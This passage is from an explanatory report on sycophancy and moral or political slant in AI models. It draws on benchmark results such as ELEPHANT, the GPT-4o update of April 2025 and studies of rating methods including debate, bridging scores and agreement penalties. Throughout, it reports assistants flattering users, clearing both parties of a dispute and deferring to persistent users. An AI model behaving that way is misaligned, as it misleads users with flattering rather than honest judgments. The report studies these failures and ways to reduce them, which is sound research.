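They then used reinforcement learning to train a separate copy of the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on each of the 40 rubrics. The prompts came from Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF, but the judge's scores replaced the human choices. After 1,000 training steps, the models trained to show the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test answers, compared with 36.9% for the models trained on the opposed rubrics. The difference, 2.95 percentage points before rounding, was positive for all 20 values and largest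 for supportiveness, at about 6 points.

A model trained with a neutral judge agreed inappropriately 37.9% of the time. Emphasising the values therefore added about 2 points, and the rest of the difference came from the opposed rubrics, which reduced agreement. The difference grew during training, from 0.3 points after 10 steps to 1.7 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000. It had not levelled off when training stopped, so a longer run might have increased it further.

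The researchers had looked for values that would cause trouble. When they tried 20 values at random, the differences went in both directions, so an AI judge does not reward agreement simply because its rubric describes a value. The experiment also used only one small model, and the main figures combine moral claims with factual claims, users' opinions of themselves and other subjects.

Replacing raters with an AI judge removes the raters' own views on abortion, but someone still has to decide what counts as a supportive answer to a user who opposes it. If the rubric rewards validating the user's view, the model can learn to agree with both sides even though no person chose an answer because they believed its conclusion. Unlike a rater's motives, the rubric is written down, so a developer can read and change it before training.

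## How released assistants answer contested moral questions

Most of the training experiments used small open models. The assistants people use every day have had longer training, which their developers mostly keep private, but anyone can observe their answers. The useful tests distinguish an assistant's tendency to agree with the user from a slant it shows with every user.

### One dispute, told from each side

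The paired posts that Yang and colleagues gave their three small models come from ELEPHANT, a benchmark by Cheng and colleagues. Cheng's team collected posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, choosing those in which the forum had judged the writer not at fault. GPT-4o then retold each story in the voice of the other person, whom the forum had blamed. A model reads the two versions separately and can answer only "at fault" or "not at fault" for the writer of each.

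On average, the 11 models in the study cleared both writers of wrongdoing in 48% of pairs. The rate was 15% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5 and 40% for GPT-4o. It ranged from 49% to 68% for the seven open-weight models, which anyone can download.

As with the small models, a high rate may reflect leniency toward everyone, or belief in whichever account the model reads, rather than deference to the user. Cheng and colleagues also rewrote the posts in the third person to try to reduce sycophancy. If models cleared people mainly to please the user, the rate should have dropped sharply once the user was no longer part of the dispute. The rate fell from 40% to 35% in GPT-4o and from 68% to 64% in the smallest Llama model, and rose from 67% to 68% in the largest. This suggests that much of the double clearing comes from leniency or from one-sided stories.

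People might also clear both writers if they read only one version each. The forum voted on the original posts, so we can't tell from its verdicts how readers would judge the retold ones. The retelling also changed some of the facts. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026) found that 52% of the retold posts had lost important details. Using only the faithful retellings lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points, though it remained substantial.

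### The same model on a website

Most researchers test models through an application programming interface (API), which lets programmers send prompts straight to a model. The public mostly uses chat websites, where the company may add standing instructions, called a system prompt, or features such as memory. In spring 2026, Klem and Peters ran 1,000 of the ELEPHANT pairs through both APIs and chat websites (*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, 2026). The table shows how often each model found neither writer in a pair at fault.

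| Model | Through the API | On the website |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% |

Chance does not explain the differences. Klem and Peters ran every pair three times on the websites, and all three runs gave the same result for 91% of the pairs. Raters' choices during training can't easily explain the differences either, since each row compares two ways of accessing what is nominally the same model. The researchers could not determine which feature of the websites was responsible.

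A single number also describes an assistant poorly, because results can differ between the API and the website. Through the API, DeepSeek's model was about four times as likely as ChatGPT to clear both sides, but on the websites the two were almost equally likely to do so.

### Eleven models and human advisers

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, which found that people rate approving replies more highly, also compared 11 models with human advisers. The version *Science* published in March 2026 reports that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", a difference of 49 percentage points.

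In the 2025 preprint, people responding to requests for general advice affirmed the user's action in 39% of the replies that took an explicit position. The models did so in 77% to 94%, with an average of 87%, which is 48 points above the human rate. The *Science* version also gives 48 for these requests. The figure of 49 may be an average that includes its other two sets of prompts, where the corresponding figures were 51 and 47.

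These percentages leave out most of the replies. About 68% of the human replies neither explicitly approved nor explicitly disapproved of what the user had done, and the same was true of 57% to 86% of each model's replies. Counting every reply changes the picture:

| Share of all replies | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly approve | 12% | 11–40% |
| Explicitly disapprove | 19% | 2–7% |

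Some models approved about as rarely as people did, but all of them disapproved rarely, and much less often than people. This is the most consistent difference between models and people, and it would be expected if raters penalize opposition more than they reward enthusiasm, as they did in several of the experiments. The shares in the table are less reliable than the headline figures because human annotators often disagreed about which replies were neutral and which implicitly approved.

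The choice of human advice matters too. Most of it was the highest-voted comments on Reddit, and the rest included replies from professional advice columnists. Most of the voters were presumably bystanders, and the comments they favoured were often critical. This is a weak hint in favour of the author-coupling conjecture, since independent readers seem to have rewarded replies that the person asking might have marked down. But Reddit voters may simply like bluntness more than other people do.

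The models also affirmed the writer in 51% of 2,000 posts where the forum had blamed the writer. The human rate for these posts is zero because the researchers selected only posts with that verdict. One writer had left bags of rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins, and GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable". Few people would call leaving rubbish in a park a contested moral question, and the posts concern private conduct rather than public controversies such as abortion.

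### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them. This is the clearest public case of a developer linking users' ratings to an assistant's agreeableness.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said that the update had focused too much on short-term feedback. A few days later, OpenAI added that the update had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

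One of the changes added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed the changes had collectively weakened its primary reward signal. Weakening that signal could lead training to reward agreement even if users' tastes stayed the same. Suppose the primary reward scores agreeing answers 0.3 points below disagreeing ones, while the thumbs reward scores them 0.5 points above. If the thumbs reward has half the weight of the primary reward, the combined gap is −0.3 + 0.25 = −0.05, which slightly discourages agreement. If the two have equal weight, the gap is +0.2, which encourages it.

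Users' ratings also influenced the decision to release the update. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, some of OpenAI's testers thought the model seemed slightly "off". Nobody had explicitly told them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway because it did well in A/B tests, which compare how different users react to different versions.

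OpenAI then rolled the model back, which took 24 hours, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy*. OpenAI withdrew the whole update, so the rollback can't show how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. Earlier versions of GPT-4o also treated the two sides of a dispute inconsistently. The version that told both writers they were not at fault in 40% of the ELEPHANT pairs dated from November 2024, five months before the update.

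The mechanism fits the theory of author-coupled labelling well, since the person who clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down usually also wrote the prompt. But the episode provides little evidence about moral questions in particular. OpenAI described a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. A model can do all of this without changing its position on abortion. In its explanations, OpenAI didn't separate ratings on moral questions from ratings on recipes or code, or compare the model's moral answers before and after the update. Without that information, we can't tell whether users rewarded answers that shared their convictions or just liked the warmer tone.

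### Political debates

Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026), in *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, tested four open-weight models for slant using 5,376 debates from Debate.org. In each debate, two people had argued opposite sides of a political or economic question. The researchers replayed the arguments to the models, three from the Qwen family and one from Llama. Other language models then judged whether each reply challenged, qualified, accepted or amplified the argument.

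When the models responded to one debater at a time, they ended up accepting or amplifying the arguments of 39% of left-leaning debaters, 28% of centrists, 16% of right-leaning debaters and 3% of those on the radical right. Left-leaning debaters may have argued better or chosen easier topics. The difference between left and right was 7.6 points after adjusting for the debater's apparent expertise, style and distance from the model's starting view.

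The researchers also replayed both sides of each debate in one conversation, so that agreeing with the current speaker could not explain a consistent preference. The models chose the left-leaning debater in 61% of eligible comparisons and the right-leaning one in 33%. Debate.org's human voters had split their wins more evenly. The models' choice matched the voters' only 57% of the time, which makes it less likely that the models were just picking the better debater.

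In real debates, people on the left mostly defend left-wing positions. To separate users' values from the positions they defend, Elbouanani and colleagues ran a further experiment with simulated users, based on the 62 statements in the Political Compass questionnaire. Each simulated user had a set of political values and used them to argue for an assigned position. For example, a left-wing user might oppose a tax increase because it would burden workers, while a right-wing user might oppose it because it would let the state take too much. The table shows how often the models had accepted or amplified the user's argument by the fifth turn.

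| Position defended | Left-wing user | Radical-right user |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive | 80% | 46% |
| Conservative | 37% | 11% |

The models favoured progressive positions, and they also favoured left-wing users over right-wing users who defended the same position. With other characteristics held equal, left-wing users had a 13.6-point advantage over ordinary right-wing users.

This may not reflect bias against right-wing people as such, because the users revealed their politics through their reasons. An appeal to workers' burdens may have swayed the models more than a complaint about state overreach. An OpenAI model wrote the arguments, and it may have written the left-wing ones better. Giving the same argument to users with different political labels would show whether the models favored certain people or certain reasons.

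In the simulated conversations, the models also gave way to persistent users on both sides, while still leaning left. Over five turns, acceptance rose from 40% to 68% for progressive positions and from 7% to 27% for conservative ones. The gap widened from 33 to 41 percentage points, but the odds of acceptance went from nearly nine times as high for progressive positions at the first turn to about six times as high by the fifth.

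The study did not include ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini because testing such models at this scale would have cost too much. Other researchers found a left lean in six assistants, and Americans perceived one in nearly all of 24 models, so it is plausible that some of the pattern extends to commercial products. Neither finding shows whether those products treat the same position differently when a user defends it with right-wing reasons.

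### Moral choices outside politics

A model can also lean one way on a moral question when the user gives no view. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked models from 2024 and 2025 which of two patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependants. The researchers gave each model 14 such choices, 60 times each, and compared the results with people's answers to the same questions.

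On average, people chose the less popular patient 17% of the time, while the models' averages ranged from 0.2% to 6%. Preference training could produce this uniformity, since strong optimisation exaggerates whatever most raters prefer. But sixty answers from one model may be more like one person answering sixty times than sixty people answering once, and a person with settled views would also answer consistently.

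The models disagreed when the only difference between two patients was how many people depended on them. GPT-4o, like most people, favoured the patient with more dependants, while Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the one with fewer. A bias shared by all raters would not explain these opposite choices, but the two companies' raters, or other parts of the models' training, may have differed.

The models also rarely expressed indecision, even when they had an option such as flipping a coin. Fine-tuning on a small number of human decisions made them express it more often and brought their choices closer to people's. A firm moral lean in a released model may therefore be fairly easy to change.

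### Why the answers don't reveal their cause

The results so far fit the idea that raters reward agreement and favour their own side, but other causes could produce the same answers. For example, a change in training text can make a political slant appear or disappear without any new ratings. Elbouanani and colleagues showed this by training copies of a Qwen model that differed only in whether their political articles came from Wikipedia or Grokipedia, a rival encyclopedia whose political content other researchers have found to be further to the right. After training on Wikipedia, the smaller model accepted left-wing users' arguments 13.1 points more often than right-wing users'. After training on Grokipedia, it accepted left-wing users' arguments 1.2 points less often than right-wing users'. In a larger model, the advantage for left-wing users was 8.6 points with Wikipedia and almost zero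 with Grokipedia.

Developers' written guidelines make it harder to tell why an assistant answers as it does. In its first account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said that it starts from the principles in its Model Spec, a document about how its models should behave, and uses signals such as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to teach models to apply them. If ChatGPT comforts a user who regrets an abortion, it may be following a written principle about kindness, or it may have learned that users reward comfort. Training may also have combined the two, with users' ratings determining which responses count as kind.

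System prompts could have a similar effect after training. An instruction to be warm and supportive might lead an assistant to tell both sides of a quarrel that they were not at fault, even if its raters had preferred frank answers. Klem and Peters suggest such instructions as a possible reason three of the four models were more lenient on the models' own websites, but they could not test this.

Balanced answers are just as hard to trace. An assistant may set out both sides of the abortion debate because its raters preferred balance, or because its developer later told it to, even though its raters strongly favoured their own side.

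## What moral ratings should count as and how to collect them

Suppose a rater believes doctors should be free to end the lives of dying patients who ask for it. She reads two answers about euthanasia, one for legalisation and one against, and picks the one she agrees with. The developer's reason for asking her determines whether it should correct her choice, discount it or obey it. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three roles a rater can have. She can extend the designers' judgment to cases they have no time to review, supply evidence, or exercise authority as a representative of the public.

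### Extending the designers' judgment

On the extension model, a rater should choose as the designers would. If they ask her to pick the better-reasoned answer and she picks one for its conclusion instead, she has made a mistake, and they can overrule her. OpenAI's work on InstructGPT fits this model. Coyne notes that OpenAI's researchers described themselves as aligning InstructGPT to their own preferences, and that they screened labellers partly by how often the labellers agreed with them.

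The best argument for this model is accountability. A company that decides how its assistant discusses euthanasia can't blame the raters for the result. The main objection is that a few employees then decide what millions of people read about a contested question. Coyne calls this a risk of elitism and paternalism.

Designers can partly meet the objection by asking only for good reasoning and leaving the conclusion open. But students in Evans and colleagues' experiments accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions despite strict instructions. The designers who check the raters' work may make the same mistake, since they also have opinions about contested questions such as euthanasia.

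### Supplying evidence

The rater's choice is at best weak evidence that euthanasia is morally right, but it has some value because she may, for instance, have nursed dying patients. Coyne adds that people in the right position can often foresee harms that outsiders miss, which is a reason to include disabled and terminally ill people among the raters.

Many weak judgments can add up to strong evidence if each rater is more likely to be right than wrong and their mistakes are independent. If 101 such raters each have a 55% chance of being right, the majority is right about 84% of the time. If each has a 45% chance, the majority is wrong about 84% of the time. For euthanasia, nobody has a set of known correct answers that would show which case applies, and raters who share a church or a newspaper do not make mistakes independently.

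Coyne concludes that the evidence model doesn't suit questions where reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard settles the matter. A moral realist could reply that disagreement doesn't prove there is no right answer. Even if there is one, a developer would still need a way to identify the better judges of a question such as euthanasia without first deciding who is right about it.

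The rater's choice could instead be evidence about public opinion, like one response to a poll. The developer would then need a representative sample and should record the percentage of raters who chose each answer, not only the winner. The raters would also need to have opinions on the questions they are asked. Ghafouri and colleagues compared the scores that the same person gave to pairs of similar items, and found that they differed by at least 15 points in 20% of pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms. They also warn that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean comforting. Asking the same raters again won't reveal this difference, because each may answer consistently.

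Even with an accurate poll, the developer has to decide how the assistant should respond. If 65% of people favour legalisation, it doesn't follow that the assistant should argue for it every time, or 65% of the time.

### Exercising authority

On the authority model, a rater's choice is like a vote. She doesn't have to justify it, and favouring her own side is no more a bias than voting for her own party. But Coyne argues that a lone annotator has no such authority, and that raters acquire it only as a random or representative group, and probably only if the developer agrees to be bound by their choices. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports that the annotators for Community Alignment were told to "rely solely on your own opinion". That instruction suits a vote or a poll, but it doesn't by itself give the annotators any authority.

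Coyne recommends this model for political controversies because the public has a stake in how assistants handle them. His example is whether an assistant should take a stance on who won the 2020 American election or decline to answer. A question about how an assistant should behave is better suited to a vote than a choice between two essays on euthanasia, because someone who supports legalisation can still vote for an assistant that explains both sides.

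The strongest objection is that training can follow the majority and ignore everyone else. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) warns of this and presents a proof that a single reward cannot align a model with diverse preferences. In the earlier example with independent raters, 30% of the pool held the minority view, but at strength 5 the assistant gave the minority's answer only 8% of the time.

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) describes a related problem in labels that separate hateful posts from merely offensive ones. Majority labels seemed to make models overconfident about posts that annotators disagreed on. But each post had three annotators, so a lone dissenter may have misread it, and the paper only hypothesizes that the problem extends to reward models.

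People often accept losing one vote under majority rule because they expect to win others, but a religious minority that loses on euthanasia, abortion and most other moral questions has less reason to accept it. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that no way of combining conflicting preferences is neutral, so models should learn each person's preferences instead. A model trained this way could end up telling each user what she already thinks about euthanasia. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) proposes non-negotiable minimum standards that would override many preferences. Someone would have to write those standards, which is harder for euthanasia than for cruelty.

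Coyne draws out what each role requires of the rating process:

| Role of the rater | Who should rate | Check against designers' answers or other raters? | How to combine choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extends designers' judgment | People who judge as the designers would | Yes | Usually by majority |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Against other raters | Usually by majority |
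| Evidence about public opinion | A representative sample | No | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | A random, representative panel | No | By a rule that needs its own moral defence |

A developer defeats its own purpose if it treats raters as representatives of the public but dismisses those who disagree with its staff. Coyne warns that a company could advertise public input while keeping control, and so appear to pass on responsibility that it still has.

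### Choosing who rates

Having strangers rate the answers stops users from rewarding answers that agree with their own opinions. However, its effect on sycophancy is untested, and it can slant the model toward the view most of the strangers hold. Strangers may also misjudge what the user wanted.

A panel with equal numbers from each side removes the slant only if both sides are equally partisan. Suppose half the raters support legalising euthanasia and half oppose it. If everyone picks their own side's answer 80% of the time, each answer wins half the comparisons. If supporters pick their own side's answer 90% of the time and opponents 70%, the answer for legalisation wins 60%.

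Developers would have to balance the panel by its members' views on the issue itself. Stray and colleagues found that Americans' positions on the death penalty and labour unions were only loosely related to the main liberal–conservative divide, so equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans might not balance a panel on euthanasia. If the public splits 70–30 on an issue, the developer also has to choose between a panel that represents the public and one that gives each side equal weight.

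Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, used simulated raters based on American survey data to test how much the mix of raters matters. They trained pairs of copies of the same model, one on feedback from a pool of 90% Democrats and the other on feedback from a pool of 90% Republicans, then asked both copies 160 new questions on which the parties differ. The copies chose different answers to 12% of the questions in one model family, 21% in another and 41% in a third. In all fifteen pairs, the copy with mostly Democratic raters gave more Democratic answers on average.

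In a smaller experiment, the researchers replaced half or all of each copy's feedback with pooled feedback from the general population. The copies differed on 31.9% of questions with no pooled feedback, 16.9% with half pooled and 3.8% with all of it pooled. The researchers ran each condition only once, on one model with half a billion parameters. They also measured only whether the copies became more alike, which would happen even if the copies were all just adopting the majority's view.

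Balanced preference data did not always prevent agreement with the user. Törnberg and colleagues also trained models on an even mixture of Democratic and Republican preferences, stating the user's party in every example. Mistral-7B then answered Democrats and Republicans differently on 19% to 24% of new questions, while a small Qwen model did so on only 3% to 4%, though they trained each model only once. The Mistral result suggests that a balanced panel could still teach an assistant to agree with users on both sides if its members rate answers to their own prompts.

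A balanced panel also usually produces one score per answer. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points out that even methods designed for diversity can reduce several acceptable answers to a single target.

### Separating reasoning from agreement

A developer could ask raters which answer they agree with and, separately, which is better reasoned, then train only on the second judgment. Coyne recommends rating each quality separately, with its own raters and instructions. Separate ratings would take more of the raters' time, and they work only if people can judge an answer's reasoning independently of whether they agree with it.

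Stray and colleagues asked participants to rate each answer on seven statements, including whether they approved of it, whether it was fair and whether it included their view. The ratings correlated strongly, which suggests that people were mostly giving one overall verdict. But the wording made some difference. Raters approved of balanced answers less than answers on their own side, but found them almost as fair. Asking about fairness might therefore remove most of the advantage that answers on the rater's side have over balanced ones, though it may not reduce the larger penalty for answers that oppose the rater.

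Narrower questions might work better, such as whether one step follows from another or whether opponents of euthanasia would recognise their own case in the answer. No one seems to have trained an assistant on such ratings of moral arguments and compared it with one trained on overall preferences.

Recording each rater's position would also allow a statistical correction. Suppose a rater's choice depends on the difference in quality between the two answers, d, plus a bonus, b, for the answer on her own side. Supporters of legalisation then choose the pro-legalisation answer with log-odds of d + b, and opponents choose it with log-odds of d − b. If 85% of supporters and 30% of opponents choose it, the log-odds are 1.73 and −0.85, so d is half their sum, 0.44, and b is half their difference, 1.29. A model trained on d alone would predict that the pro-legalisation answer wins 61% of the time,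 whatever the mix of raters.

The calculation assumes that both sides give their own answer the same bonus. If supporters are more partisan than opponents, the calculation counts their extra partisanship as quality. This correction also appears to be untested on contested moral questions.

### Showing raters a debate

In a debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person judges between them. Someone who favours legalising euthanasia would have to read the case against it, including replies to her own side's arguments. Researchers have tested this on people with strong beliefs, but the debates were about factual claims.

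For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Participants judged whether claims about the disease were true, before and after either a debate or a conversation with a single AI adviser. The adviser was equally likely to argue for the right or the wrong answer.

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before single adviser | After single adviser |
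|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate improved accuracy by about 7 percentage points for both mainstream judges and sceptics. Its advantage over the single adviser was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, though the sceptics' result could easily be chance. The advantage differed between the groups because the adviser made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate.

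Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, with 507 people across five experiments, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after advice from a single adviser. The debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve. With roughly 90 people in one group and 80 in the other, the 9-point difference in final accuracy could be due to chance.

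Combining the judges' votes after the debate gave better results. When votes were weighted by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve results further.

Debate did not reliably make AI judges more accurate, and it can entrench a judge's existing opinion. Carro and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either a correct or an incorrect general belief about each topic. After the debates, its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when the belief was correct and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it was incorrect. Results varied among other models, and Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected some of its false beliefs.

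Nobody can measure the success of a debate about euthanasia by accuracy. A better test would be whether supporters and opponents agree more about the quality of the arguments afterwards, even if they still disagree about the law. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) used subjective questions, but only AI judges, and left the effect of debate on judges' prior beliefs to future work. Its main finding was that AIs argue better for views they already favour, so an AI debater could bring its own slant into the debate. Debate also takes far longer than clicking on a preferred answer. Each task in the study by Rahman and colleagues took about 11 minutes.

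### Rewarding approval from both sides

Another approach is to accept that raters favour their own side and reward answers that both sides like. Stray and colleagues propose a standard they call maximum equal approval. Among the answers for which no alternative raises one side's approval without lowering the other's, they choose the one that the two sides approve of most equally. On all twenty of their issues, at least one answer had approval above 0.60 from both sides. Balanced answers met the standard on 60% of issues, compared with 15% for the next best type of answer.

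Community Notes, the system that adds context to misleading posts on X, already ranks notes in a similar way. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the formula that predicts a user's rating of a note:

rating = μ + i_user + i_note + f_user × f_note

Here μ is the general level of ratings, and i_user is how generously the user tends to rate. The product f_user × f_note measures how well the note suits the user's viewpoint. The remaining term, i_note, is the note's appeal across viewpoints, and the system uses it as the helpfulness score.

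This can change which answer wins in the approval ratings that Stray and colleagues collected. If 90% of raters are liberal, the average rating is 0.72 for the liberal answer and 0.69 for the balanced one, so the liberal answer wins under ordinary averaging. If we instead set f_user to +1 for liberals and −1 for conservatives, and ignore differences in generosity, an answer's appeal across viewpoints is the midpoint between the two sides' average ratings, whatever the share of liberals in the pool. That midpoint is 0.61 for the liberal answer and 0.69 for the balanced one, so the balanced answer wins.

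Li and colleagues propose using this score to train language models. A reward model would predict how different kinds of people would rate a note, and the system would calculate the note's score from those predictions. They offer this as a research direction and do not test it. They warn that such training could teach models to write bland, inoffensive notes, or polished ones that appeal to everyone but are false.

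The closest training experiment, *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), used a model with 70 billion parameters to write statements that small groups with different opinions could endorse. People preferred its statements to several strong alternatives, including opinions written by individual people. But a statement for a group has a different purpose from an answer to one user, who may want help arguing her case.

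Approval from both sides doesn't prove that an answer is good. Supporters and opponents of euthanasia might both like an answer that overlooks disabled people's fear of being pressured to die. Some people also object to hearing the other side at all, although Stray and colleagues found that participants strongly disliked balanced answers in only 4% of cases, compared with 14% for one-sided ones.

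### The agreement penalty

Shapira and colleagues leave the ratings alone and correct the reward. For prompts that express a false belief, they subtract an amount λ from the score of every answer that agrees with the user:

corrected reward = r(y) − λ × A(y)

As before, A(y) is 1 if the answer agrees and 0 if it doesn't. The aim is to subtract just enough to stop training from raising agreement above the base model's rate. Let m₁ be the average of exp(βr) over the base model's agreeing answers, and m₀ the same average over its disagreeing answers. Ordinary training multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀, and the penalty multiplies them by exp(−βλ). The two effects cancel when

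λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀)

If this is negative, training already reduces agreement and λ is set to zero.

When agreeing answers win 60% of comparisons and scores are equal within each group, the penalty λ is 0.405, the same as the reward gap. With this penalty, agreement stays at 50% at strength 5 instead of rising to 88%. The penalty can differ from the gap when scores vary within a group. In the earlier example where some anti-abortion answers were abusive, the gap was −0.24, but training at strength 1 still raised agreement to 65%. Keeping agreement at 50% in that case requires a penalty of 0.63.

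The penalty doesn't change how agreeing answers rank against one another, so training still favours the better-written ones. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the ways to keep agreement from rising, this one stays closest to the result of ordinary training.

They did not train a model with it. The nearest test is *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024), which found a signal of sycophancy inside reward models and subtracted it from the reward. This made several open models less sycophantic, but the paper did not test whether the smallest sufficient penalty preserves more of the benefits of training.

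Setting a separate λ for every prompt would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty that holds average agreement steady across many prompts. Either version needs software that can detect agreement. This is hard because people often imply their views, and a model may learn during training to endorse a view in wording the detector misses.

The larger problem for moral questions is that the penalty applies only to prompts that express a belief listed as false. Without the list, the penalty would also discourage agreement with users who are right. To list opposition to euthanasia, a developer would have to decide that opponents of euthanasia are wrong.

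Listing both sides doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the base model supports legalisation in 70% of its answers, regardless of who asks, and independent raters choose the answer for legalisation 62% of the time. At strength 5, ordinary training would raise the model's support for legalisation to about 96%. With supporters, the penalty holds it at 70%. With opponents, training reduces agreement with the user, so the penalty is zero and support still rises to about 96%. The assistant would then argue for legalisation more often to people who oppose it than to people who favour it.

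### Written principles and AI judges

A developer can reward even treatment instead of using a list of false beliefs. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) describes a training method with two AI judges, one for helpfulness and one for bias. The bias judge has a left–right pair for reference. A balanced answer earns 4 points, a slight lean in either direction earns 2 and a strong lean earns 1. Helpfulness can earn up to 3 more points, which discourages answers that are balanced but uninformative.

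This reward doesn't require anyone to decide whether euthanasia is right, and raters' opinions of it don't affect the score. But the judge has to decide what counts as balanced, and may itself be biased. A rubric can also reward agreement by accident, as the experiment with rubrics for supportiveness and social harmony showed.

*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) turns principles into separate parts of a rubric, each with an adjustable weight, which makes the developer's choices easier to inspect. Its tests include sycophancy and political lean, with answers to 2,000 questions on 25 political topics scored from liberal to conservative. A developer who wanted a different political lean could change a weight instead of hiring different raters, so a slant also becomes easier to introduce on purpose.

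Someone still has to choose the principles. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method for training on an AI's judgments, the designers write the principles the AI applies. Coyne therefore sees this choice as an extension of the designers' judgment. In a variant called Collective Constitutional AI, members of the public choose the principles, so their authority could replace the designers'.

A representative panel could decide, for example, that an assistant should explain both sides of the euthanasia debate unless the user asks for help with only one side. The rater from the opening example would then vote once on that rule, instead of rewarding her own side each time she compared two answers. No study seems to have compared an assistant trained on such a rule with one trained on the same people's ratings of individual answers.
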